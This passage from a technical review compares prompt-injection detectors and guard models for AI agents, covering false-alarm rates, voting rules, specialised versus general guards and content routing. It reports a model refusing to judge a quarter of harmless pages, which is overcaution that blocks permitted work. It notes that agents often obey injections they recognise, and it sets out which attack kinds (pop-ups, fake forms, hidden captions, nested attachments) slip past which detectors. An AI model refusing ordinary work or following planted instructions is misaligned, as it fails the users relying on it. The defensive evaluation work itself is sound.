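Separate thresholds for email, web pages, documents and code would therefore take about 4,000 confirmed harmless items. A builder who runs one general guard with a different threshold for each channel needs just as many, because the total depends on the number of thresholds, not the number of models. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* gives some reason to set separate thresholds, since its own carried over to unfamiliar tools more reliably than a single threshold did.

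Model judges are harder to tune because they tend to give round numbers. Asked for the probability that an email was phishing, Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different answers across the whole collection and GPT-4o gave 10, while a small fine-tuned classifier (BERT) gave 1,176. Bista and colleagues compared ordinary tuning on a validation set with the method above, aiming for 1% false positives each time:

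| Detector | False positives, ordinary tuning | Detection, ordinary tuning | False positives, new method | Detection, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

With so few distinct scores, the threshold can produce only a few false positive rates, and GPT-4o had none available between 0.1% and 1.5%. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o gave a finer scale and 73.2% detection at 0.5% false positives, but took three times as many calls. Both models are now old, but a builder can check a newer judge in minutes by counting its distinct scores.

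When a judge returns only yes or no, the builder can adjust only its prompt, as *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) points out. Fomin tried four prompts on the same small judge. One caught 11% of indirect injections with 1.4% false positives. Another, which told the model to act as a security analyst, caught 93% with 18.9% false positives, and it flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails. A builder who uses one judge with a different prompt for each channel therefore has to test each prompt as a new detector.

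Bista and colleagues also set BERT's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on Enron emails, but the rate was 2.1% on another public mail collection. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found a larger jump in a monitor that raises an alarm when a guard's scores become unusual. Its false-alarm rate was 4.3% on uniform traffic and 23.4% on a harmless mixture of chat, code and creative writing. Resetting the threshold on a representative mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. A general guard constantly receives this kind of mixture, so its calibration set needs to include every channel in realistic proportions.

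Once the guard is running, someone still has to label a sample of items to learn how many flags were wrong. The share of items blocked doesn't show this, and neither does the number of disagreements between an old policy and a new one. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guard in production, treats both figures as leads to investigate.

### How false alarms add up over a task

The estimate that a 200-call Claude Code session would have a 55% chance of a wrongful block comes from a simple formula, which also applies to detectors that read tool outputs. If a detector flags a share f of harmless outputs, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n outputs is:

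1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

PIGuard flagged 100 of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, or 29.5%. The 97 tasks averaged about 3.5 outputs each, so the formula predicts that PIGuard would block 1 − 0.705^3.5, or about 71%, of the tasks. It blocked 58 of them, or 59.8%.

The prediction is too high because the errors were not independent. PIGuard's 100 false alarms fell on only 58 tasks, and a second false alarm in an already blocked task does no further harm. One likely reason for the clustering is that outputs from the same tool share a format, so a detector that flags one will often flag the next.

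Tasks also vary in length, and that alone would lower the prediction somewhat. But length can't explain the differences between detectors that read the same outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of outputs and blocked 69.1% of tasks, close to what the formula predicts. Prompt Guard 1 flagged slightly more outputs, 31.9%, but blocked only 53.6% of tasks because its false alarms were concentrated in fewer tasks. The rate per output doesn't show this concentration, so builders would do better to count blocked tasks directly.

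For lower rates and longer tasks, again assuming independent errors, the formula gives these shares of blocked tasks:

| False-positive rate per output | 3.5 outputs | 20 outputs | 200 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% | 18% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.35% | 2% | 18% |

A builder can also work backwards from the share of tasks, b, that users would tolerate losing:

f = 1 − (1 − b)^(1/n)

To avoid blocking more than 5% of tasks with 20 outputs each, a detector's false-alarm rate per output must be no higher than about 0.26%. Few tests are large enough to confirm a rate that low. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on 339 AgentDojo outputs, but a detector with a true rate of 0.9% would do that about one time in twenty. At that rate, it would block about 16% of the 20-output tasks. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a test needs about 3,000 harmless outputs with no false alarms.

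Published false-positive rates don't always use the same unit. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts a whole agent run as one item and treats it as a false positive if the guard intervenes at any step. A 5% rate per run is far better than 5% per output. For runs of 20 steps with independent errors, it corresponds to the 0.26% above.

Liu assumes that any flagged output blocks the whole task, so the number of blocked tasks is a worst case. An agent that can skip one email or finish another way will lose fewer tasks. Even so, false alarms seem to determine how much work gets done. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards on agents that act in simulated physical surroundings and found that completion of safe tasks closely tracked the false-positive rate. For one guard, adding a camera image lowered false positives from 26.8% to 18.1% and raised completion from 45.2%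 to 50.7%. With no guard, the agents completed 61.9%.

False alarms compound in the same way within a single long output. Many small detectors read only 512 tokens at a time, or a few hundred words. Prompt Guard's instructions are to split longer text into segments and keep the highest score, so every segment is another chance for a false alarm. Liu ran PIGuard and several other detectors on only the start of the text, which avoids the extra false alarms but misses any attack placed later. Length can also be a problem for detectors that use larger models. *PIShield* (2025) reports extremely high false-positive rates on long documents for three of them.

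### Combining verdicts by any flag or by majority

A builder with several detectors has to decide how many must object before the system acts. Suppose three detectors each flag 1% of harmless items and make independent errors:

| Rule | False-positive rate | Detection if each catches 60% | Detection if each catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1% | 60% | 30% |
| Any of three | 3.0% | 94% | 66% |
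| At least two of three | 0.03% | 65% | 22% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 22% | 3% |

Acting on any detector's flag raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Requiring a majority nearly eliminates false alarms, but it improves detection only when each detector catches more than half the attacks. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) proves that the false-alarm rate of a majority vote shrinks exponentially as detectors are added, provided that each detector's own rate is well below the share of votes needed. For the same reason, the detection rate falls towards zero when most detectors miss most attacks.

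Real detectors are not independent. *VSCOUT* (2026), a method for finding outliers in monitoring data, uses similar formulas but checks the combined rate on normal data, because its indicators often rise together. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) mapped the errors of several injection detectors and found that they missed different attacks and raised false alarms on different harmless items. Using them as a group therefore catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms.

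*WAInjectBench* (Yinuo Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on attacks against web agents. The team collected 991 malicious and 2,707 harmless text segments and ran five text detectors on them. Three were Prompt Guard 2, PromptArmor (a prompt for GPT-4o) and DataSentinel (a model trained against a simulated attacker). The other two, a test with a secret key and a simple classifier, caught none of the malicious segments.

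| Text, and what the attacker wrote | Best single detector | Any of five | Majority of five | Harmless segments flagged by any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments and issues | 60.7% | 60.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Emails and messages | 54.8% | 71.0% | 0% | 3.5% |
| Image captions, with instructions | 40.4% | 40.4% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Image captions, no instructions | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Web text, form fields with instructions | 100% | 100% | 90.3% | 1.3% |
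| Web text, form fields without instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Web text, pop-ups | 0.9% | 1.4% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Web text, other instructions | 95.6% | 98.2% | 0% | 1.3% |

The gain on email comes from very few messages. PromptArmor caught 17 of the 31 malicious messages. DataSentinel caught 12, including five that PromptArmor missed, so together they caught 22. DataSentinel also flagged six of the 173 harmless messages, while PromptArmor flagged none.

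On comments and issues, the extra detectors only added false positives. PromptArmor caught 51 of the 84 attacks and flagged two of the 806 harmless segments. The other four detectors caught no attacks and flagged 18 more harmless segments. No two detectors flagged the same harmless segment, so the group's false-positive rate of 2.5% is the sum of its members' rates. A builder with these results would run DataSentinel on email, if the extra catches were worth the false alarms, and leave it off for comments. Builders can use a different combination of detectors for each channel without training a new model.

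The harmless comments and issues came from 120 web pages, which averaged 6.7 segments each. If one flag is enough to reject a page and errors are independent, the group would reject 1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.7, or about 15.5%, of harmless pages.

Majority voting eliminated all false alarms, but also almost all correct detections. Two of the five detectors never recognised an attack, so a majority required PromptArmor, DataSentinel and Prompt Guard 2 to agree. Form fields with explicit instructions were the only inputs on which all three often did. Weak detectors do little harm in a group that flags an input when any member flags it, as long as they rarely raise false alarms, but in a majority vote, each attack they miss counts as a vote for "safe". The Singapore government's pools of judges, which averaged scores instead of counting votes, also tended to perform worse as they grew.

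If every detector in a group misses an attack, no rule for combining their verdicts can catch it. One malicious caption gave a false price for a product and contained no instruction, and the text detectors caught almost no attacks of this kind. They also missed pop-ups, but a prompted GPT-4o that read screenshots instead of text caught 75.5% of the pages containing them. This supports combining detectors that examine different evidence. However, when five image detectors were combined so that a flag from any one counted, they flagged 16.8% of harmless screenshots.

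Liu and colleagues also tried training the simple classifier on one kind of attack at a time. After training on half of the malicious comments, it caught 90% of the other half but no attacks of any other kind. A narrow detector can evidently become good at its own channel with very little effort, but testing it on the attacks it was built for doesn't show whether it will catch new ones in the same channel.

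### Sharing one false-alarm budget

Suppose a builder will accept false alarms on 1% of harmless items and wants four detectors to read every item, with any one flag being enough. The group's rate is never lower than that of its most trigger-happy member and never higher than the sum of all four. Giving each detector a quarter of the budget, 0.25%, therefore keeps the total within 1% however the errors overlap. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. If the errors are independent, the Šidák correction allows slightly more:

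rate per detector = 1 − (1 − 0.01)^(1/4) ≈ 0.251%

Leong describes both and warns that the second may not be valid for detectors whose errors are related. The difference between the two is too small to justify that risk.

The main drawback is that each detector in the group catches less at its stricter threshold. In the email tests by Bista and colleagues, halving the target from 1% to 0.5% lowered BERT's detection only from 99.5% to 99.2%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 87.5% to 72.9%. At 0.1%, BERT still caught 96.8% and Claude caught 4.0%. A detector with coarse scores is therefore a poor fit for a group that must share a small budget.

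Detectors that each read a different channel don't have to divide the budget at all. Every item meets only one of them, so the overall rate is an average weighted by traffic:

overall rate = (share of email × email rate) + (share of web × web rate) + …

Four detectors with a 1% false alarm rate each give 1% overall if each reads only its own channel, but could give as much as 4% if all four read every input. The builder can also set different rates for different channels without raising the total. Suppose an agent reads 600 web pages, 300 emails, 50 documents and 50 code files a day, all harmless. A rate of 1% on every channel produces ten false alarms a day, and so does 0.5% on web pages, 2% on emails and 1% on the rest. The uneven rates may be better if the email detector catches many more attacks at a looser threshold and the web detector misses only a few more at a stricter one.

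When several detectors read the same item, the builder can also calibrate them as one. The system computes p for each detector, takes the smallest as the group's score, and sets a threshold for that score on a fresh set of harmless items. If the detectors often flag the same harmless items, this permits looser individual thresholds than splitting the allowed false-positive rate equally among them. It would gain almost nothing with errors like those on WAInjectBench's comments and issues, where no two detectors flagged the same harmless segment.

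## Whether general or specialised models detect more

The detectors in the replay tests differed in training data, size and design, so their scores can't show whether a builder should train one guard model on everything or several models on a part each. A fair test would give both designs the same total size and the same training data, then compare them on sources that neither was trained on. Few published comparisons meet all three conditions.

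### The argument from task interference

Mo and colleagues argue that different threats need different decision boundaries, the lines between what a guard flags and what it lets through. They give the example of an agent deleting emails without permission, which is unsafe but may not fit any usual definition of harmful content or a cyberattack. A single model stores all its boundaries in the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so training that sharpens one boundary can blur another. Mo and colleagues call this task interference.

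GuardZoo is a benchmark built from nine existing datasets. It has 32,460 samples and covers 15 categories of violation, including self-harm, cyberattacks and agent safety. Three language models labelled every sample, and human annotators settled the 12,327 on which the models disagreed.

About 35% of the unsafe samples fall into more than one category. In one such sample, a user asks for the details of a doctor's appointment, and the calendar entry contains an instruction to give someone called Amy permanent access to a smart lock. The agent starts to follow the instruction. Mo and colleagues label the sample as an agent-safety violation, a cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour.

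Their system, RouteGuard, is the router with five experts described earlier. Each expert has 0.6 billion parameters (0.6B) and learns to name the violations in its own domain and to output "none" for everything else, including violations in another expert's domain. The router has to call three experts to label the smart-lock sample in full. The domains are types of threat, so the router should send an email and a web page containing the same instruction to the same experts.

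### What RouteGuard gained

F1 combines precision with the detection rate. GuardZoo's main measure is macro F1, which averages the scores for the separate categories:

macro F1 = (F1 for category 1 + … + F1 for category 15) / 15

Macro F1 gives rare and common categories equal weight. Mo and colleagues calculate it only on unsafe samples, so it measures how well a guard names the type of violation but not how often it flags harmless content. A builder who only needs to block or pass each item should look first at the safe-or-unsafe accuracy.

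The single models below had the same training data as RouteGuard. The last column covers two collections of chat and moderation data that Mo and colleagues kept out of training.

| Guard | Safe-or-unsafe accuracy | Macro F1 | Macro F1, unseen sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, single | 87.41% | 62.65 | – |
| RouteGuard, 0.6B router | 86.28% | 67.76 | – |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, single | 89.17% | 69.93 | 20.55 |
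| RouteGuard, 4B router | 89.21% | 70.24 | 31.01 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, single | 88.99% | 70.54 | 19.23 |
| RouteGuard, 8B router | 89.19% | 70.99 | 30.37 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, single | 88.20% | 68.80 | 28.93 |

The best RouteGuard beats the best single model by 0.45 points of macro F1. A 7-point gain in one of the 15 categories would produce that gap, and some categories are very small. Only 70 samples in the whole benchmark have child abuse as their sole violation, so the test set can't hold many more than 14 of them. The best versions of the two designs differ by 0.04 points on the decision to block or pass, or about two of the roughly 5,160 test samples.

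With a 0.6B router, RouteGuard scores 5 points higher on macro F1 than a single 0.6B model but is slightly worse at telling safe from unsafe. It contains six 0.6B models, or 3.6B parameters in total, and a single 4B model does better on both measures. RouteGuard may still use less compute, because no expert runs on items that the router classifies as harmless.

The differences are larger in some domains than in others:

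| Domain | Expert, 0.6B | Single model, 0.6B | Expert, 8B | Single model, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.37 | 80.64 | 93.62 | 83.12 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.68 | 80.62 | 83.66 | 81.37 |
| Physical harm | 78.63 | 73.12 | 80.29 | 78.34 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.53 | 82.58 | 83.31 | 82.80 |
| Social risks | 70.66 | 68.94 | 71.82 | 74.23 |

In agent safety, a 0.6B expert scores 11 points higher than an 8B single model. In the other domains, the experts lead a single model of the same size by at most 6 points, and at every size the single model scores higher in at least one domain. At 4B it scores higher in two, social risks and non-violent misconduct. These results suggest that sharing parameters is not a serious problem for every threat.

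Agent safety may also differ from the other domains in format, since its samples are mostly records of an agent's tool calls and their results, while much of GuardZoo consists of prompts and conversations. The agent expert probably specialises in a format as well as a threat, so Mo and colleagues' results don't separate the two effects. If format explains the gain, the result favours channel detectors, because emails, web pages and code differ more in format than in the threats they carry.

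On the unseen sources, RouteGuard beats single models from the same Qwen3Guard family by 10 to 11 points. But Llama Guard 3, a single model from Meta, comes within about 2 points of RouteGuard, so the choice of base model matters nearly as much as splitting the work among experts. Every score is less than half what it was on familiar sources. All three agent datasets were in the training pool, so this test doesn't show whether the agent expert keeps its lead on unfamiliar records.

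Mo and colleagues also tested whether five generalists would do as well as the specialists. They trained five 0.6B models on all the categories, varying only the random starting point, and trained a router to choose among them. With a 0.6B router, calling two generalists gave a slightly higher macro F1 than RouteGuard. With a 4B router, the specialists did better. Specialising therefore seems to help only when the router is good enough to choose the right specialist.

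### Uneven results from off-the-shelf guards

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 existing guards on rules drawn from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains. Many guards did well in some domains and badly in others. These are F1 scores for a selection:

| Guard | Finance | Education | Cybersecurity | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 49.6 | 28.6 | 81.6 | 13.8 |
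| Llama Guard 4 | 58.5 | 33.5 | 83.5 | 39.0 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 90.4 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 63.8 |
| MDJudge 2 | 76.9 | 77.9 | 89.1 | 56.5 |
| LLM Guard (using GPT-4o) | 85.9 | 62.9 | 83.9 | 49.0 |
| Best of all 19 | 90.4 | 80.0 | 89.1 | 64.0 |

The code-generation domain covers risks such as insecure or biased code from a language model. It doesn't measure how well a guard finds instructions that strangers hide in code, so it can't replace a test of the code channel.

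About half the samples in this benchmark are harmless, so a guard that flagged every sample would catch all the unsafe ones with 50% precision, for an F1 of 66.7. No guard reached that score on code generation. F1 can also rank a guard that does no better than chance above a more cautious one. Kang and colleagues also conclude that small guards can outperform large ones, partly because the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8B version, 48.5 against 42.3. But the 1B model caught about half the unsafe samples in every domain, and about half its flags were wrong, which is the result expected from flagging samples at random.

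Kang and colleagues also compared successive versions of Llama Guard on Instagram's rules. Average F1 rose from 29.4 in the first version to 60.5 in the fourth, but the score for hate speech peaked at 77.7 in the third and fell to 73.4 in the fourth. Task interference could explain the drop, but so could either of the changes Meta made between versions, to the training data and to the underlying model.

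### Training one model on several formats

Pham and colleagues have the opposite concern, that a specialised model learns to recognise danger in only one format. They trained UniGuard, the small guard described earlier, on 1,000 cases in five formats, 8,482 samples in all. They started from a 0.6B version of Qwen3Guard, the model family also used for RouteGuard's experts.

Training minimises the sum of three penalties, or losses:

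total loss = classification loss + 0.3 × contrastive loss + calibration loss

The classification loss is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The contrastive loss acts on the model's internal representation of each item, which is a list of numbers. For an item i and another version j of the same case, it is:

contrastive loss = −log [ exp(s_ij / 0.07) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / 0.07) ]

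Here, s is the similarity between two representations, and the sum runs over the items compared with i in that training step. The loss falls as versions of one case move closer together and other cases move farther away. Pham and colleagues checked the effect by finding each item's nearest neighbour in their development data. The neighbour was another version of the same case 3% of the time in the original model, 18% after training without the contrastive loss, and 43% with it.

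The calibration loss discourages the model from being confident about one version of a case when it does badly on the others. Let c be its confidence in its verdict on one version, and r the average probability it gives the correct label on the other versions:

calibration loss = 0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

Suppose the guard is 95% confident about a prompt, but gives the correct label an average probability of 60% when the same case appears as a conversation or an agent's log. After the 0.05 tolerance, it is overconfident by 0.30, and the loss is 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018. The loss would be half as large if the guard were underconfident by the same amount, because a person or a stronger model can review cases where the guard's confidence is low.

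Pham and colleagues tested UniGuard on three benchmarks. ATBench contains long records of agents using tools, PolicyGuardBench pairs agent records with a policy, and DynaBench asks whether an interaction follows a stated policy. The scores are F1:

| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, the starting model | 9.83 | 4.26 | 56.67 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.40 | 64.78 | 74.93 |
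| AgentDoG 4B, for agent records | 71.10 | 60.64 | 65.92 |
| PolicyGuard 4B, for policy violations | 7.05 | 87.59 | 72.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.52 | 81.79 | 76.90 |

UniGuard gained 45 points on average over its starting model. PolicyGuard did reasonably well on DynaBench but was nearly useless on ATBench. AgentDoG was also weaker outside its own format, but less so, scoring 4 and 9 points below UniGuard on the other two benchmarks.

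Each specialist still beat UniGuard on the benchmark for its specialty. PolicyGuard scored almost 23 points higher on PolicyGuardBench. PolicyGuard's larger size doesn't explain the gap, since a 4B UniGuard scored only 65.80. Adding data derived from PolicyGuardBench's training set raised the 0.6B UniGuard to 70.26, still far behind. However, both specialists had an advantage, because PolicyGuard and PolicyGuardBench come from the same paper, and AgentDoG and ATBench share several authors.

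Most of UniGuard's gain came from its training data. Ordinary training on the rewritten cases raised average F1 from 23.6 to 55.7, and adding the two extra losses raised it to 68.7. A builder could therefore get most of the benefit by training an ordinary guard on examples in every format the agent reads.

The benchmarks were also closer to UniGuard's training data than the phrase "unseen formats" suggests. UniGuard was trained on synthetic agent records, so ATBench contained a familiar kind of input in a new layout. When Pham and colleagues removed single-agent records from the training data, UniGuard's ATBench score fell by 4 points. Removing prompts or conversations changed the score by less than 0.2 points.

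UniGuard also kept its earlier abilities. On eight tests of prompts and responses, its F1 was on average 0.35 points lower than before. This is evidence against task interference as a general rule, because even a small model learned new formats with almost no loss on the old ones.

The extra losses did reduce the model's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 43 to 8 points. Pham and colleagues then chose a confidence threshold at which UniGuard would decide at least 80% of the development cases without review. On the three benchmarks, it decided 73% to 78% of cases without review, but only 34% to 42% without the calibration loss.

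These comparisons don't include false-positive rates. If half the items in ATBench were unsafe, flagging every item would score 66.7, slightly above UniGuard's score. A builder would need to test UniGuard on harmless agent records before relying on it.

### Small web detectors against frontier models

Perplexity and its academic partners have published a much larger test for web pages, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They collected 38,675 injections, most of them from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. For each injection, they kept the wording, rewrote the page around it to remove private details, and made a second copy of the page without the injection.

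The pairs prevent a detector from succeeding by learning that attacked pages tend to cover certain topics or use certain layouts. Chen and colleagues used them to train BrowseSafe-Guard, a pair of 0.8B detectors, one for text and one for screenshots. The training loss has a term that compares the two copies:

pairwise loss = ln(1 + exp(0.5 − a + b))

Here a is the detector's raw score for the attacked page and b is its score for the clean copy. The loss is 0.97 when both pages score the same and 0.004 when the attacked page scores 6 points higher. The detector is also trained with an ordinary classification loss, because in use it scores a single page without a clean copy to compare it with.

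Agents can receive a web page as HTML (its source code), Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks) or an accessibility tree (the outline that browsers build for screen readers). The text detector handles all three, so it is fairly general across formats even though it is limited to the text channel.

Half the test pages contain an attack, which makes it possible to work out approximate detection rates from the published scores. "FP" is the false-positive rate:

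| Detector | HTML, caught | HTML, FP | Markdown, caught | Markdown, FP | Accessibility tree, caught | Accessibility tree, FP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 97.9% | 1.4% | 93.8% | 7.4% | 91.9% | 5.8% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, stricter threshold | 97.2% | 0.8% | 83.5% | 0.9% | 83.5% | 1.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.5% | 14.3% | 96.7% | 15.1% | 96.1% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.1% | 22.7% | 97.7% | 19.2% | 97.6% | 17.5% |
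| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% | 77% | 3.8% | 77% | 4.8% |

BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector, has the highest F1 on all three forms. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro catch more attacks on Markdown and accessibility trees, but they also flag two to three times as many clean pages. On every form, BrowseSafe-Guard at its stricter threshold catches more attacks than Claude Opus 5.5 and raises fewer false alarms.

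If an agent reads 20 clean pages in Markdown and errors are independent, BrowseSafe-Guard has a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm at its default threshold and a 16% chance at the stricter one.

Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge 25% to 30% of the pages, depending on their format. On the HTML pages it did judge, its false-positive rate was 6.5%. Counting refusals as flags raises the rate to 23.6%, which is closer to what a builder would see if the software blocked every page the guard refused to judge.

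Screening 1,000 pages with BrowseSafe-Guard's text detector costs about $0.18 on a rented graphics processor. Screening the same number with the frontier models costs between $18.95 and $180.61, at least 100 times as much.

On screenshots, BrowseSafe-Guard scored 93.3 F1 with 6.1% false positives. The best of four prompted models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 78.7 F1 with 28.1% false positives. Chen and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models on screenshots, so these results are weak evidence of how a strong general model would do.

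BrowseSafe-Guard had also trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection as the 9,175 test pairs. The frontier models had only a written policy, and they answered yes or no, so the researchers had no threshold to adjust. The results show that a small detector trained on many examples from the test collection can beat a much larger model that had none, but not that a web detector would beat a general guard trained on the same pages. The injections carry dates, so Chen and colleagues could have trained on earlier attacks and tested on later ones, but they don't report doing so.

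This benchmark's "web page" category is also broad. It includes 1,355 email pages, 1,566 code repository pages and 6,612 shared documents, all of which a browser agent reads as web content. Chen and colleagues report detection by page form rather than site type, so a builder can't tell whether the detector is weaker on email than on news.

In 74% of the cases where a model in the study followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged that injection when asked only to classify the page. An agent may still obey an attack it can recognise, which is a reason to run a separate guard, whether general or specialised.

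### Flagging a page when any form looks suspicious

A detector can catch an attack in one form of a page and miss it in another. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, caught 73.7% of attacks on the page form where it did best. When a flag on any of the three text forms counted as a detection, its rate rose to 87.7%. DeepSeek V3.1 gained 9.4 percentage points from the same change. Every form contained the injection, so the extra detections came from differences in how the models processed each form.

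Chen and colleagues give no false-positive rate for this rule, but GPT-OSS flagged 30%, 15% and 35% of clean pages in the three forms. Rejecting every page that is flagged in any form would therefore reject between 35% and 80% of clean pages, which is far too many for most agents.

The rule would be more practical with BrowseSafe-Guard. At the stricter threshold, its three false-positive rates add up to just under 3%, so flagging on any form would reject at most that share of clean pages. A builder would still have to measure how many extra attacks the rule caught.

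### A web detector on other people's attacks

An outside test of Perplexity's earlier detector, BrowseSafe, gives a better idea of how such a model handles unfamiliar pages. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WebSentinel*, took attacked pages from five other research projects. They compared BrowseSafe with PromptArmor, the general detection prompt for GPT-4o, and with their own system. The figures are miss rates:

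| Attack | BrowseSafe | PromptArmor | WebSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake forms and duplicated page elements | 74.3% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Pop-ups with misleading instructions | 86.6% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Altered pixels | 89.0% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Instructions in comments and bug reports | 7.1% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Pop-ups, emails and messages from a separate benchmark | 10.4% | 20.1% | 0.7% |

BrowseSafe did better than PromptArmor on the last two groups, but missed most of the attacks in the other three. Over all the attacked and clean pages, PromptArmor, the general prompt, was right 87.1% of the time, and BrowseSafe, the web detector, 71.9%. A detector built for the right channel can still miss most attacks of a kind it wasn't trained to find.

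WebSentinel is also built on GPT-4o. It extracts the parts of a page where attacks tend to appear, such as forms, pop-ups, comments and emails, then asks the model questions about each one. Some questions apply to every part, such as whether the text pressures the reader or duplicates something already on the page. Others depend on the type of part, such as whether a form requests sensitive data. Removing these questions raised the miss rate on fake forms from 1.2% to 30.3%, and the false positive rate on a set of ordinary pages from 1.3% to 19.7%.

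This is a compromise between the two designs, in which one general model follows narrow instructions for each kind of content. Its overall accuracy of 99.1% is probably inflated, because Wang and colleagues chose which parts to extract with these five attacks in mind.

### Which comparisons are fair

In *JavelinGuard*, a vendor's study, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) came close to isolating the effect of specialisation. They trained several detectors from the same base model of about 400 million parameters, using the same 120,021 samples. The simplest, Sharanga, has one plain output layer. Mahendra has a better way of combining information from across the text, a deeper output network and a loss that gives hard examples more weight. Raudra keeps those changes but has separate output networks for jailbreaks (attempts to override a model's rules) and prompt injections.

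| Test | Sharanga | Mahendra | Raudra |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavelinBench | 88.9% | 94.5% | 96.2% |
| ToxicChat | 97.3% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| ImprovedLLM | 94.3% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| BIPIA | 88.0% | 84.8% | 82.4% |

Comparing Raudra with Sharanga suggests that separate outputs help on three of the four tests. But Mahendra, which doesn't have separate outputs, has nearly the same accuracy as Raudra, so most of the gain came from the other changes. The BIPIA test has only 125 items, and Raudra and Sharanga differ by seven. BIPIA also may not have been new to any of the three models, because Datta and Rajasekar trained them on the collection behind PIGuard (then called InjecGuard), in which Liu found BIPIA inputs.

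Set against the conditions for a fair test, the main comparisons look like this:

| Comparison | Same size | Same training data | Sources new to both | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-safety expert and single model | Yes | Same pool | No | Expert, by 10 to 14 points of F1 |
| Five specialists and five generalists | Yes | Same pool | No | Specialists, but only with the larger router |
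| RouteGuard and single Qwen3Guard | No, RouteGuard is larger | Yes | Yes | RouteGuard, by 10 to 11 points of macro F1 |
| Raudra and Mahendra | Nearly | Yes | Partly | Neither consistently |
| UniGuard and the two format specialists | No | No | No | Each specialist on its own benchmark |
| BrowseSafe-Guard and frontier models | No | No | No | BrowseSafe-Guard, by F1 |
| BrowseSafe and PromptArmor | No | No | Probably | PromptArmor |

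No comparison meets all three conditions. The closest ones suggest that using a separate detector for each threat does little to improve the decision to block or pass, and that specialising may help a lot when the inputs also have a distinctive format. Narrow detectors' larger gains come from tests on the kind of data they were trained on. Those gains matter to builders with many examples from one channel, but they could also train a general guard on the same examples.

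None of these studies trained separate detectors for email, web pages, documents and code and compared them with one model trained on all four. A builder with labelled data could do so by training five copies of the same small base model, one on all the data and four on one channel each. The test items should come from senders, sites and projects absent from the training data, and every detector should be set to the same false-positive rate on each channel. As a control, the builder could train four more copies on all the data, each from a different random start, and combine their verdicts. If this group did as well as the four specialists, any gain the specialists showed over the single general model would have come from running more models, not from specialisation.

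## Routing content and closing the gaps between narrow detectors

A narrow detector can only catch what reaches it. If a router chooses the detector, the rate that matters is a product:

detection through the router = router's hit rate × detector's detection rate

The hit rate is the share of injected items that the router sends to the right detector, and the formula counts every other injected item as missed. In the earlier hypothetical office assistant, the general guard catches 80% of injected items and the web specialist catches 95%. The specialist therefore catches more than the general guard only if the hit rate is above 80/95, or about 84%.

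| Channel | Specialist's detection rate | Hit rate needed to beat the general guard | Caught at a 90% hit rate, rest unscreened | Caught at a 90% hit rate, rest to the general guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 95% | 84.2% | 85.5% | 93.5% |
| Email | 90% | 88.9% | 81.0% | 89.0% |
| Documents | 85% | 94.1% | 76.5% | 84.5% |
| Code | 60% | Never | 54.0% | 62.0% |

If the router sends 90% of items to the right specialist and nothing screens the other 10%, the four specialists catch 801 of the year's 1,000 injected items, while the general guard catches 800. With a perfect router the specialists would catch 890, so misrouting one item in ten removes nearly all of their lead. Sending the leftover 10% to the general guard raises the total to 881. Sending all code there as well raises it to 899, slightly more than the specialists would catch with a perfect router.

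The last column assumes the router can tell when it has failed. An item that goes to the wrong specialist never reaches the fallback, and its fate depends on w, the share of such items that the wrong specialist happens to catch. The hit rate needed is then:

(general guard's rate − w) / (right specialist's rate − w)

If w is 30%, the web specialist needs a hit rate of 77% instead of 84%. But w may be close to zero, as it was for the WAInjectBench classifier trained only on malicious comments.

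### Content inside other content

Suppose a supplier's email has a Word document attached, and a code sample in the document contains a comment addressed to the agent. The router follows its rule and sends the email to the email detector, which reads the message body, finds an ordinary note and lets the email through. The document and code detectors never run, even though the router made no mistake.

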